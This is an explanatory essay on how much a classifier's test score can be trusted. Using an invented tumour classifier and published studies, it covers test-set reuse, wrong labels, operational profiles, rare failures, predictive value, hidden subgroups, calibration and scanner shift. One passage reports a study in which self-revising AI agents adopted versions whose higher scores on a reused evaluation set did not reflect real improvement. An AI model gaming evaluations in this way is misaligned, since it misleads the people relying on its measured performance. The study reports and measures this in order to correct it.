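A score supports a confidence interval only if the model is independent of the test set, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If a developer tries 20 versions and reports the best, the interval is easy to correct because the number of versions is known. The correction is much harder when each version depends on the previous versions' scores, which Dwork and colleagues call adaptive reuse.

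Reusing a test set can greatly inflate the score. In an extreme example, an analyst who has never seen an image submits random answers for the 1,000 test patients, learns the score, and reverses every answer if the score is below 50%. Repeating this 401 times produces sets of answers that are each right for about 51.3% of the test patients on average. A majority vote among them is right for about 69% of the test patients, but on new patients the analyst would still be guessing and get 50% right.

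By Hoeffding's bound, there is at least a 95% chance that none of the 401 random submissions scores more than 57%. The bound does not apply to the vote, because the analyst built the vote from the earlier scores. Each of those 401 scores revealed a little about the test labels, so the vote is in effect fitted to them.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the danger depends on how much information the developer has received about the test set. If all the feedback fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ feedback histories, each leading to one final model, and the bound can treat all these models as if the developer had chosen them in advance. Ten yes-or-no answers to the question "is this version better than the last?" allow 1,024 histories. For 1,000 patients, this widens Hoeffding's margin from 4.3 points to 7.3. The 401 answers in the example widen it to about 37 points, which is more than the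 false gain of 19 points.

One proposal for reusing a test set safely puts a program between the developer and the test data. The program compares the model's performance on the training and test sets. If the two are close, it only confirms this. Otherwise it returns the test score with random noise added. The developer can then query the program a huge number of times, as long as the models don't overfit too often. But *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that developers mostly kept using ordinary test sets.

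Ordinary reuse of test sets has done less harm in practice than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years to test models, closely following the original collection procedures. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images, largely because of a distribution shift rather than adaptive overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that newer models which did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones. This is evidence against adaptive overfitting, because the developers of the newer models had had more time to adapt to the old test sets.

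Competitions gave a similar result. On Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, teams see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and the organisers use another part for the final ranking. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the ranking during the contest predicted the final one remarkably well, even with thousands of teams.

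In-distribution accuracy is more reassuring for someone choosing between two models than for a hospital that wants to know how often one model is right. The original ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so the margin of error on a score is less than half a percentage point. Yet models scored more than 11 points lower on a new test set built to replicate it. Even a careful repeat of the same procedure seems able to produce a different distribution.

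Researchers have offered several reasons why reusing test sets did so little harm. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less room for lucky differences between them. Having many possible answers also helps, because a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 categories is almost always wrong and reveals little. A tumour classifier with only two answers lacks this protection. Researchers may also learn little from most of their attempts because they mainly react to clear improvements over the previous best.

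*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) casts doubt on this last explanation. It simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, each made up of several tasks. Even when the leaderboard showed only new records, the attacks made the top scores misleading and the choice of the best model less reliable. Few developers would deliberately attack their own test set, but an automated search that keeps whatever raises the score may have a similar effect.

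*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studied such a search, in which AI agents repeatedly revise themselves and test each revision on the same evaluation set. Even with 10,000 evaluation cases, one existing method adopted 71 versions whose higher scores did not reflect real improvement. The paper's method, REUSE, kept the average gap between measured and true performance within one standard error of zero. So the evidence from 2019 may not apply to a developer who lets an agent tune the tumour classifier on the 1,000 test patients.

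### Wrong labels

The patients' recorded diagnoses can be wrong too. Suppose 2% of the 1,000 labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would score 98%. If the tumour classifier's errors are independent of the labelling errors, its measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, where a is its true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. A measured 95% then corresponds to a true accuracy of 96.9%, which is above the interval of 93.5% to 96.3%.

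The errors may well be related, though. If the same radiologists labelled the training and test images, the classifier could have learned to repeat their mistakes. In the worst case, it agrees with all 20 wrong labels, and only 930 of the 950 answers marked correct are right. In the best case, it disagrees with all 20, and 970 of its answers are right. Label errors alone therefore mean that its true accuracy on these patients could be anywhere from 93% to 97%, before any sampling error, and labelling more patients in the same way would not narrow that range. Zhao warns that errors in judging outcomes can create false precision.

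A developer might ask a second expert to review the 50 cases in which the classifier and the label disagree. This review can only raise the score, because it can reveal labels that wrongly counted against the classifier but not those that wrongly counted in its favour. A fair check also needs a random sample of the 950 cases in which the classifier and the label agree.

### The operational profile

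Software engineers met the problem of unrepresentative tests long before machine learning did. They describe how people will use a program by its operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs and conditions it will meet. If P(x) is the probability of input x in use, and F(x) is 1 when the program fails on x and 0 when it doesn't, then

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x)F(x).

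A demand is one occasion when the program has to work, such as one image to classify. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, if every wrong answer counts as a failure, a neural network's probability of failure on demand is its error rate under the operational profile. For the tumour classifier, the estimate is 5%, provided the test patients match the patients it will see. The safety standard IEC 61508 includes only dangerous failures in the probability of failure on demand, which a hospital might take to mean missed tumours. The classifier missed 25 tumours in the test, so this estimate is 2.5% per patient, and it would be lower where fewer patients have tumours.

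The same classifier can be more likely to fail in one hospital than in another. Suppose movement blurred 100 of the 1,000 test images, and the classifier got 32 of these and 18 of the 900 sharp ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 5%. In a hospital where 30% of the images are blurred, it would be wrong in 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 32% = 11% of cases. Zhao therefore treats reliability as a property of a system together with its users.

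Zhao also separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often failures will happen. A collection of difficult tumours is good for finding weaknesses, but the share that the classifier gets wrong doesn't estimate its error rate in a clinic. If the developer knows the operational profile, they can still use the collection to estimate that rate by weighting each case to correct for how often it occurs in use.

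Developers often don't know the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that developers usually collect balanced data so that the model learns every category, and that ordinary accuracy testing relies on the assumption that the test set represents the inputs the model will receive in use. Their method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the model errs on random small variations within each cell, and weights these error rates by how often real inputs fall into each cell.

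On CIFAR-10, the model misclassified 8.5% of the test images, but the method estimated its error rate at 23.4%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the test error was 2.4% and the estimate was 3.7%. On three artificial datasets of points in a square, the estimates were lower than the test error. These differences depend on whether the variations resemble those that occur in use. If the test images were a random sample from the operational profile, they would already contain natural variations in the right proportions, and the plain test error would be an unbiased estimate. The method assumes that all variations within a cell are equally likely, but changes in lighting, for example, may not be. The image experiments also covered only the most frequent cells and gave no margin of error.

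More recent work studies language models, where the unit of use is hard to define because one task can take several turns of conversation. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) assesses workflows in which several language-model agents work together. It divides the inputs into types of similar difficulty, estimates the failure probability for each type, and weights the estimates by how often each type appears in a log of real use. A short log leaves these frequencies uncertain, so the paper uses a range of possible values for each. A hospital could estimate its own frequencies in the same way from its record of last year's images, even before anyone has labelled them.

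### Failures too rare to test for

A perfect test result doesn't rule out failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Larger values of p make a perfect result less likely, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without a complication.

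If the classifier had missed none of the 500 tumours, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one tumour in 10,000, a developer would need to test it on 30,000 tumour patients without a miss. One miss would raise the number to about 47,000.

For the most critical systems, the numbers are hopeless. Aviation rules require fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour from some systems in civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a reasonable target, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They then ask what a failure-free test can show. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

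t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours, an observer would first have to see 10⁹ of them, which would take about 114,000 years. An observer can claim more only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini looked for grounds for such a belief in the developers' record, the program's structure and mathematical proofs, and found none of them sufficient.

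Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion from classical statistics. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected time until the first failure is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test.

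The tumour classifier seems to fit this exception, since a scanner produces a few images an hour, while a computer taking a tenth of a second per image could classify a million in 28 hours. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also check whether each answer is correct, which for the classifier requires a million patients with confirmed diagnoses.

A hospital may not need a failure rate anywhere near as low as 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. A test on 1,000 patients can support a claim of about 95% accuracy on scanner A, and a test on 30,000 patients with tumours could support a claim that the model very rarely misses a tumour. Both claims apply only to patients and images like those in the test.

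## What an average hides even on the same scanner

A doctor using the tumour classifier on scanner A sees an image marked "tumour" and has to decide what to do for that patient. The 95% accuracy figure doesn't help her much, even though it was measured on the same scanner.

### What a positive result means

Suppose again that the 50 errors were 25 missed tumours and 25 false alarms, so that sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The classifier then flagged 500 of the test patients, 475 of whom had a tumour. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are right, is therefore 95%.

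Half of the test patients had a tumour, because the developer wanted plenty of tumours to test on. Now suppose the hospital uses scanner A for screening, and 1% of the people it scans have one. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have a tumour, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 positive results are right, or about 16%. If p is the share of people who have a tumour, then

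PPV = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

| Share with a tumour | Tumours flagged per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | PPV | Chance of a tumour after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.05% |

Accuracy is 95% in every row. A positive result is 19 times as likely for a tumour patient as for a healthy person (95% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of a tumour by 19. In screening, the odds go from 1:99 to 19:99. For half of the positive screening results to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% without losing any sensitivity.

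A classifier with a PPV of 16% can still be useful. In a screening programme, a positive result usually leads to a closer examination, and this classifier has narrowed 10,000 people down to 590 while missing five tumours. But it would be a mistake to assume that 95% of those 590 have cancer.

The kind of error matters just as much. Two classifiers could both have 95% accuracy in the test, one by missing 50 tumours and raising no false alarms, the other by missing none and raising 50 false alarms. In screening, the first would have a PPV of 100% but would miss ten of the 100 tumours, while the second would find all 100 with a PPV of 9%. A program that labelled everyone "no tumour" would have 99% accuracy in screening, higher than the original classifier.

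The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the share of tumours changes. Patients referred because of symptoms may well have larger, more obvious tumours than people in a screening programme. If so, the classifier's sensitivity will be lower in screening, because sensitivity is itself an average over different kinds of tumour.

### Rare types inside a good average

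Suppose that 25 of the 500 tumours are of a faint, flat type, and that the classifier misses 15 of these and ten of the other 475. Its sensitivity is 95% overall, but 98% on the common types and 40% on the faint one. A classifier that misses a share e of all tumours can miss up to e/w of a type that makes up a share w of them. If e is 5%, it could miss every case of a type that makes up 5% of tumours.

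Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, gave this problem its name. In hidden stratification, a labelled category contains distinct groups of cases that nobody has labelled, and the model may do much worse on some of them than its overall score suggests. One of their examples was a model that detected hip fractures in pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the fractures by location and appearance, which gave these results among others:

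| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Pertrochanteric (just below the neck of the thigh bone) | 319 | 99.7% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtle, at any location | 38 | 90.0% |

The model missed about 12 fractures, and about seven of them were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only one in eight of all fractures. These numbers are small, but the differences between the two weak groups and the whole set were statistically significant.

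The gap was larger in a chest X-ray model for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air around it. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and the PPVs were 0.90 and 0.60, respectively. About 80% of the test cases had a drain, so they dominated the overall AUC of 0.87. The model was most needed for patients without a drain, because those with one are already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

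The exact size of this gap is a little uncertain. If all three AUCs used the same images of patients without the condition, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91.

A model can do badly even on a common group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a model to sort X-rays of the upper limb into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, but 0.98 for images with metal hardware such as screws (11% of the dataset) and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease (43%). The signs of joint disease are subtle, and the dataset's labels were also poor, with only 60% of these cases marked as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure would harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

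A hospital can look for such groups in several ways. A specialist can list the subtypes in advance and label the test set by subtype, but will miss any that aren't on the list. An auditor can search the errors for patterns, which is how the chest drains were found, but could easily overlook a rare group. A program can also cluster the images by the model's internal features and compare the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On the upper-limb X-rays, the clusters had nearly the same shares of hardware and joint disease.

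*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test separately on each relevant group, such as patients of one ethnicity or images from one type of scanner. This requires a record of which group each image belongs to, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the records a hospital keeps may not cover the relevant groups. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models were more likely to miss an abnormality that showed up as architectural distortion (a disturbed pattern in the breast tissue), even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, so breaking down the results by those two would not have revealed the problem.

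Some groups don't correspond to anything a hospital would record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) examines properties of the image signal itself, which can lower performance. It also casts doubt on whether clustering will find these groups reliably. Training encourages a network to ignore image properties irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the internal features used for clustering may contain little information about them.

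When the groups are known, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *WILDS* does this for CivilComments, a collection of 448,000 online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not. For each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, the toxic comments that mention it form one group and the non-toxic comments that mention it form another, which gives 16 overlapping groups. A standard model was right on 92.2% of all test comments but on only 56.0% of those in the worst group, although the training and test comments came from the same platform.

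Chance alone would put the lowest of 16 scores somewhat below the average, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. It relied on group labels in the training data.

### When a doctor can rely on the model's confidence

Most classifiers also give a probability with each answer, and a doctor could use that probability to decide which images to read herself. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

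To measure calibration, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Here are two invented classifiers that each get 950 of the 1,000 test patients right:

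| Average confidence in the bin | Classifier 1: patients | Classifier 1: right | Classifier 2: patients | Classifier 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| 99% | 850 | 840 (98.8%) | 970 | 928 (95.7%) |

The ECE is 0.0015 for classifier 1 and 0.032 for classifier 2. Suppose a doctor accepts every answer in the 99% bin and reads the other images herself. With classifier 1, she reads 150 images, which include 40 of the 50 errors, and accepts ten wrong answers. With classifier 2, she reads only 30 images and accepts 42 wrong answers, although she would expect about ten from the stated confidence.

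High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks made fewer errors than older ones but were worse calibrated. It also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, often worked best. The developer divides the model's raw scores by a temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities, and chooses the T that best fits a set of held-out cases. For a classifier with two possible answers, a T of 1.5 turns a confidence of 99% into 95.5%. The same answer remains the more probable one, so accuracy doesn't change.

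Temperature scaling would bring classifier 2's confidence in its most confident answers roughly into line with their accuracy, but classifier 2 would still be less useful than classifier 1. The doctor would know that about one in 23 of those answers was wrong, but not which ones. In the extreme case, a classifier with 95% accuracy could attach a confidence of 95% to every answer. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help her choose which images to read.

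Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, therefore also use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. It reflects both calibration and how well the model separates easy cases from hard ones. Lower scores are better. Classifier 1 scores 0.038, classifier 2 scores 0.047 and the classifier with constant confidence scores 0.0475.

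### Calibration when the patients or the source change

A classifier can become miscalibrated on the same scanner if the share of patients with tumours changes. Suppose a classifier calibrated on the balanced test set, where half the images show tumours, gives an image an 80% chance of showing one, or odds of 4:1. In a screening programme where 1% of patients have a tumour, the same image has odds of 4:99, or a chance of about 4%. A hospital can calculate this correction if it knows what share of its own patients have tumours, and if tumours and healthy tissue look the same as in the test set.

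A change in the images themselves is harder to correct. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of artificial distortion, each at five strengths, to two standard image collections. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images worked well under mild distortion, but the calibration error rose sharply as the distortion increased. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, did better, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

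Distorted photographs may not represent a change of scanner well. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including a change of mammography scanner and a change in the staining of lymph-node tissue. Ensembles again improved calibration. Models adapted from large pretrained networks were also better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both on the original data and after the shift, so the trend reported in 2017 may no longer apply to current models.

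Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the cases used for fitting the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary cases. For single models, this improved calibration after the shift on all eight tasks, presumably because the unfamiliar photographs lowered the fitted model's confidence overall, but it worsened calibration at the source on several of them. A developer who chooses a calibration method by its ECE on scanner A could therefore reject the one that would work better on scanner B. For ensembles, adding the photographs often worsened calibration even after the shift.

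Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, try to avoid this trade-off during training. They remove fine detail from some of the training images, on the theory that this is mainly what shifts alter. They also adjust any training step that would worsen calibration on the source data. They report that their method reduced a variant of the calibration error by 40% on lymph-node tissue from different hospitals.

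In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, an audit of blood-cell models, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) found a much larger failure. They tested 15 frozen encoders, which are pretrained networks that convert an image into a list of features and are used without further training. On top of each encoder, they trained a simple classifier to recognise five types of white blood cell, using 10,298 images from a single type of automated microscope. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each cell type, with every type weighted equally. F1 combines missed cells and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1.

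On held-out images from the source, the classifiers had macro-F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.997 and an ECE of 0.004. Sharma and Tapadiva then tested them on three datasets from other laboratories and imaging devices, including a smartphone. Macro-F1 fell by 34% to 72%, the average ECE rose to 0.35, and the classifiers were often wrong at high confidence. DinoBloom-L, the best encoder on the source images, ranked tenth out of 15 on the dataset with the largest shift. Classifiers built on it and on a smaller version of the same network found only 16% to 20% of the lymphocytes and labelled most of the rest as neutrophils. A classifier built on a general-purpose encoder found 82%.

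Fitting the temperature on the source data lowered the ECE only from 0.35 to 0.32, because the classifiers were already calibrated on that data and the fitted temperature was close to 1. Fitting it on labelled images from the new dataset lowered the ECE to 0.07.

Sharma and Tapadiva had to split the data by image because the public datasets don't consistently identify patients. The same person's cells could therefore be in both the training and test sets, so the scores at the source may be too high. The datasets differ in staining and preparation as well as in the microscope, so the scanner may not be responsible for the whole drop. The DinoBloom encoders had seen all three new datasets in pretraining, but two of the encoders still failed on lymphocytes.

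The mix of cell types also affected how well corrections worked. One common correction, which needs no labels, shifts and rescales the features of the new images using their own mean and spread. This helped when all cell types were equally common but lowered macro-F1 by about 0.07 with a realistic mix, in which neutrophils dominate the average. Sharma and Tapadiva's version gives each predicted cell type equal weight. It raised the mean macro-F1 in all 18 combinations of dataset and cell mix, by 0.059 on average, but lowered the ECE only to 0.29.

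*Robustness of radiomics-based machine learning to real-world MRI distribution shifts* (2026) removed the differences between patients by scanning a phantom of 16 fruits. Classifiers had to tell four types of fruit apart from measured features such as shape and texture. The researchers varied the MRI sequence (the scanner settings that determine image contrast) and how they outlined each fruit. Calibration worsened far more than accuracy, with an ECE of up to 0.4 when both changed at once.

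An earlier paper, apparently on the same experiment, came to the opposite conclusion. *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios* (Khan, Bernatz and colleagues, 2025) reported a stable ECE of about 0.12 under every shift, but also gave values of 0.25 to 0.30 for models that used all 107 features. Its models could be trained and tested on different scans of the same fruit, whereas the 2026 study kept each fruit's data together, so leakage may have made calibration look better than it was in the earlier paper. The 2026 study describes its findings as hypothesis-generating because it had only 16 objects.

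### What more data from scanner A can fix

More test patients from scanner A would make the PPV more certain. With 25 false alarms among 500 healthy patients, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 3.3% to 7.3%. At a sensitivity of 95%, this puts the PPV in screening between 12% and 23%. With 5,000 healthy patients and the same rate of false alarms, the range would be about 15% to 18%. More testing can't raise the PPV itself. That would take a classifier with fewer false alarms, which training on more images from scanner A might produce.

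Measuring sensitivity for rare types of tumour takes many more patients. If the classifier finds ten of 25 faint tumours, its true sensitivity for them could be from 21% to 61%. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends reporting such intervals for each subgroup. A hospital would need about 4,000 tumour patients to collect 200 faint tumours, and a screening programme where 1% of people have a tumour would need about 400,000 people. Searching the archive for faint tumours would be much quicker, but only if someone already knows that the classifier has trouble with them.

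Extra training images of the rare type may also improve the classifier if their labels are right. With labels like those for joint disease, a larger dataset would mostly contain more of the same mistakes. Some groups may be harder to classify for reasons that more training data can't fix. *WILDS* examined models that used data from New York's stop-and-frisk policy to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by the police had a weapon. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, and training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences.

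Calibration on scanner A is the easiest of these problems to fix, because temperature scaling fits only one number and a few hundred labelled patients may be enough. More patients from scanner A would make that estimate more precise but would not fix calibration on scanner B, which needs a different temperature. Sharma and Tapadiva recommend recalibrating separately for each scanner and site, which for temperature scaling means labelling some of the new scanner's images.

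## How a change of scanner changes the image and the score

In the invented example, the tumour classifier's accuracy falls from 95% on scanner A to 80% on scanner B. The two scanners would produce different images of the same patient on the same day, because every pixel depends on the machine and its settings as well as the tissue. The effect differs in size between MRI, CT and digital pathology slides, and experiments have given conflicting results on how much it lowers a classifier's accuracy.

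### Contrast in MRI

An MRI scanner measures radio signals from hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water and fat. Its magnet lines the nuclei up, and a radio pulse tips them out of line, after which they give off a signal that fades. Each tissue has two characteristic times: T1 describes how quickly its nuclei line up again, and T2 how quickly its signal fades. The operator sets the repetition time (TR), which is the interval between pulses, and the echo time (TE), which is the delay between a pulse and the measurement. In a standard spin-echo sequence, the brightness of a tissue is roughly proportional to

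water content × (1 − exp(−TR/T1)) × exp(−TE/T2).

Suppose healthy tissue has a T1 of 800 milliseconds and a T2 of 80, a tumour has a T1 of 1,200 and a T2 of 110, and both contain the same amount of water. The formula then gives these brightnesses:

| TR (ms) | TE (ms) | Healthy tissue | Tumour | Tumour relative to healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 24% darker |
| 4,000 | 80 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 28% brighter |
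| 4,000 | 120 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 46% brighter |

Radiologists call the first image T1-weighted and the other two T2-weighted. The last two rows could come from two hospitals that describe their protocols in the same words. A radiologist would find the tumour in either image by comparing it with the surrounding tissue. A network calculates a score from the pixel values, using weights learned from one range of contrasts. At a lower contrast, the score may fall below the threshold for "tumour".

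The flip angle, how far the pulse tips the nuclei, also changes the contrast, especially in fast sequences with a short repetition time. A stronger magnet changes the contrast too, because it lengthens T1. Guo and colleagues point out that the distributions of echo time, repetition time and flip angle differ between the GE and Siemens scans in their breast MRI dataset.

MRI pixel values also have no physical unit, so developers usually rescale each image, for example to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This adjusts only the overall brightness and contrast, so it can make the values of two tissues match between scanners, but usually not those of fat, muscle and fluid all at once.

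### Noise and sharpness in CT

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and calculates how strongly each point absorbs them. The result is in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, so a given tissue has roughly the same value on every scanner. Images from different scanners still differ in noise and sharpness.

Image noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of X-ray photons, so halving the dose raises the noise by about 41%. Sharpness depends partly on slice thickness. If a 2 mm nodule lies in a 5 mm slice, the scanner averages it with the tissue above and below, which leaves at most 40% of its contrast. The reconstruction kernel, a filter the scanner applies when it calculates the image, can sharpen fine edges and increase noise or smooth both away, and manufacturers have their own kernels. *Non-Invasive Assessment of Tertiary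 Lymphoid Structure in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a review of liver cancer imaging, lists the manufacturer, the kernel, the slice thickness and the timing of the contrast agent among the factors that affect measurements taken from scans.

Radiologists learn to ignore the grain in a low-dose scan, but a network trained only on smooth images has had no examples from which to learn the difference between grain and the texture of a tumour.

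### Stain, optics and colour on a slide

A pathology laboratory cuts a section of tissue about 3 micrometres thick and stains it, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A thicker section or longer staining makes the slide darker before it reaches the scanner. The scanner then adds its own differences. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) mentions the optics, which affect sharpness; the light source, which affects contrast; and the manufacturer's software, which compresses and processes the image.

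The size of a pixel also varies between scanners, even at the same magnification setting. Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, scanned slides at "×40" on two machines. A pixel covered 0.2530 micrometres on the Aperio AT2 and 0.2267 on the NanoZoomer XR. A nucleus 10 micrometres wide is therefore about 40 pixels wide on the first and 44 on the second. Enlarged nuclei are a sign of cancer, so the difference could mislead a network unless the developer first brings all images to the same scale.

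A pathologist soon gets used to a slightly pinker slide, but a network can respond to differences that nobody would see, because it combines thousands of pixels. Suppose scanner B makes every pixel one grey level brighter, out of 256, and each pixel also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels. In a patch of 96 × 96 pixels, the average brightness has a standard deviation of only 10/96, or about 0.1 levels. The shift is ten times as large, so a network could easily detect it. It would take an experiment to find out whether the shift makes the network's diagnosis worse.

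### Seven datasets and two manufacturers

Guo and colleagues, at Duke University, measured the effect across MRI, CT and X-ray. For each of their seven datasets, they trained one model on each of two groups of images, divided by scanner manufacturer, and tested both models on both groups. These are the mean AUCs, with standard deviations across ten runs:

| Task | Trained on | Same manufacturer | Different manufacturer | Change |
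|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, kidney tumour | other | 0.819 ± 0.059 | 0.763 ± 0.062 | −0.056 |
| CT, malignant lung nodule | GE | 0.932 ± 0.038 | 0.900 ± 0.071 | −0.032 |
| CT, malignant lung nodule | other | 0.943 ± 0.022 | 0.895 ± 0.060 | −0.048 |
| CT, head and neck tumour | GE | 0.942 ± 0.010 | 0.924 ± 0.056 | −0.018 |
| CT, head and neck tumour | other | 0.943 ± 0.009 | 0.928 ± 0.056 | −0.015 |
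| CT, virus status of throat cancer | GE | 0.749 ± 0.052 | 0.751 ± 0.053 | +0.002 |
| CT, virus status of throat cancer | Toshiba | 0.725 ± 0.128 | 0.738 ± 0.121 | +0.013 |
| MRI, prostate tumour | Siemens | 0.791 ± 0.033 | 0.505 ± 0.074 | −0.286 |
| MRI, prostate tumour | other | 0.692 ± 0.061 | 0.657 ± 0.089 | −0.035 |
| MRI, breast cancer above stage 2 | GE | 0.836 ± 0.085 | 0.764 ± 0.138 | −0.072 |
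| MRI, breast cancer above stage 2 | Siemens | 0.791 ± 0.138 | 0.796 ± 0.086 | +0.005 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | manufacturer 3 | 0.898 ± 0.042 | 0.880 ± 0.030 | −0.018 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | manufacturer 5 | 0.917 ± 0.071 | 0.801 ± 0.071 | −0.116 |

The mean change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and about −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues write that performance fell in all but three of fourteen settings, but their table has thirteen rows, three of which show small gains. The table omits the kidney model trained on Siemens images. If their count is right, that model must have lost accuracy too.

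The worst result came from the prostate model trained on Siemens images. Its AUC fell from 0.791 on Siemens images to 0.505 on other manufacturers' images, no better than guessing. The model trained on those other images lost only 0.035 when tested on Siemens images, from 0.692 to 0.657, but the drop was this small mostly because the Siemens images were easier to classify. On Siemens images, this model scored 0.134 lower than the Siemens model. On the other manufacturers' images, the Siemens model scored 0.187 lower than the model trained on them.

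Three models scored higher on another scanner's images than on images from their own scanner, but two of them still scored below the model trained on that other scanner's images. The breast model trained on Siemens images did slightly better on GE images than on Siemens images, but scored 0.040 below the GE-trained breast model on GE images. The throat cancer model trained on Toshiba images scored 0.011 below its GE-trained counterpart on GE images. The throat cancer model trained on GE images was the exception, scoring 0.026 above the Toshiba-trained model on Toshiba images. These comparisons are rough because the two models in a pair may have had different amounts of training data.

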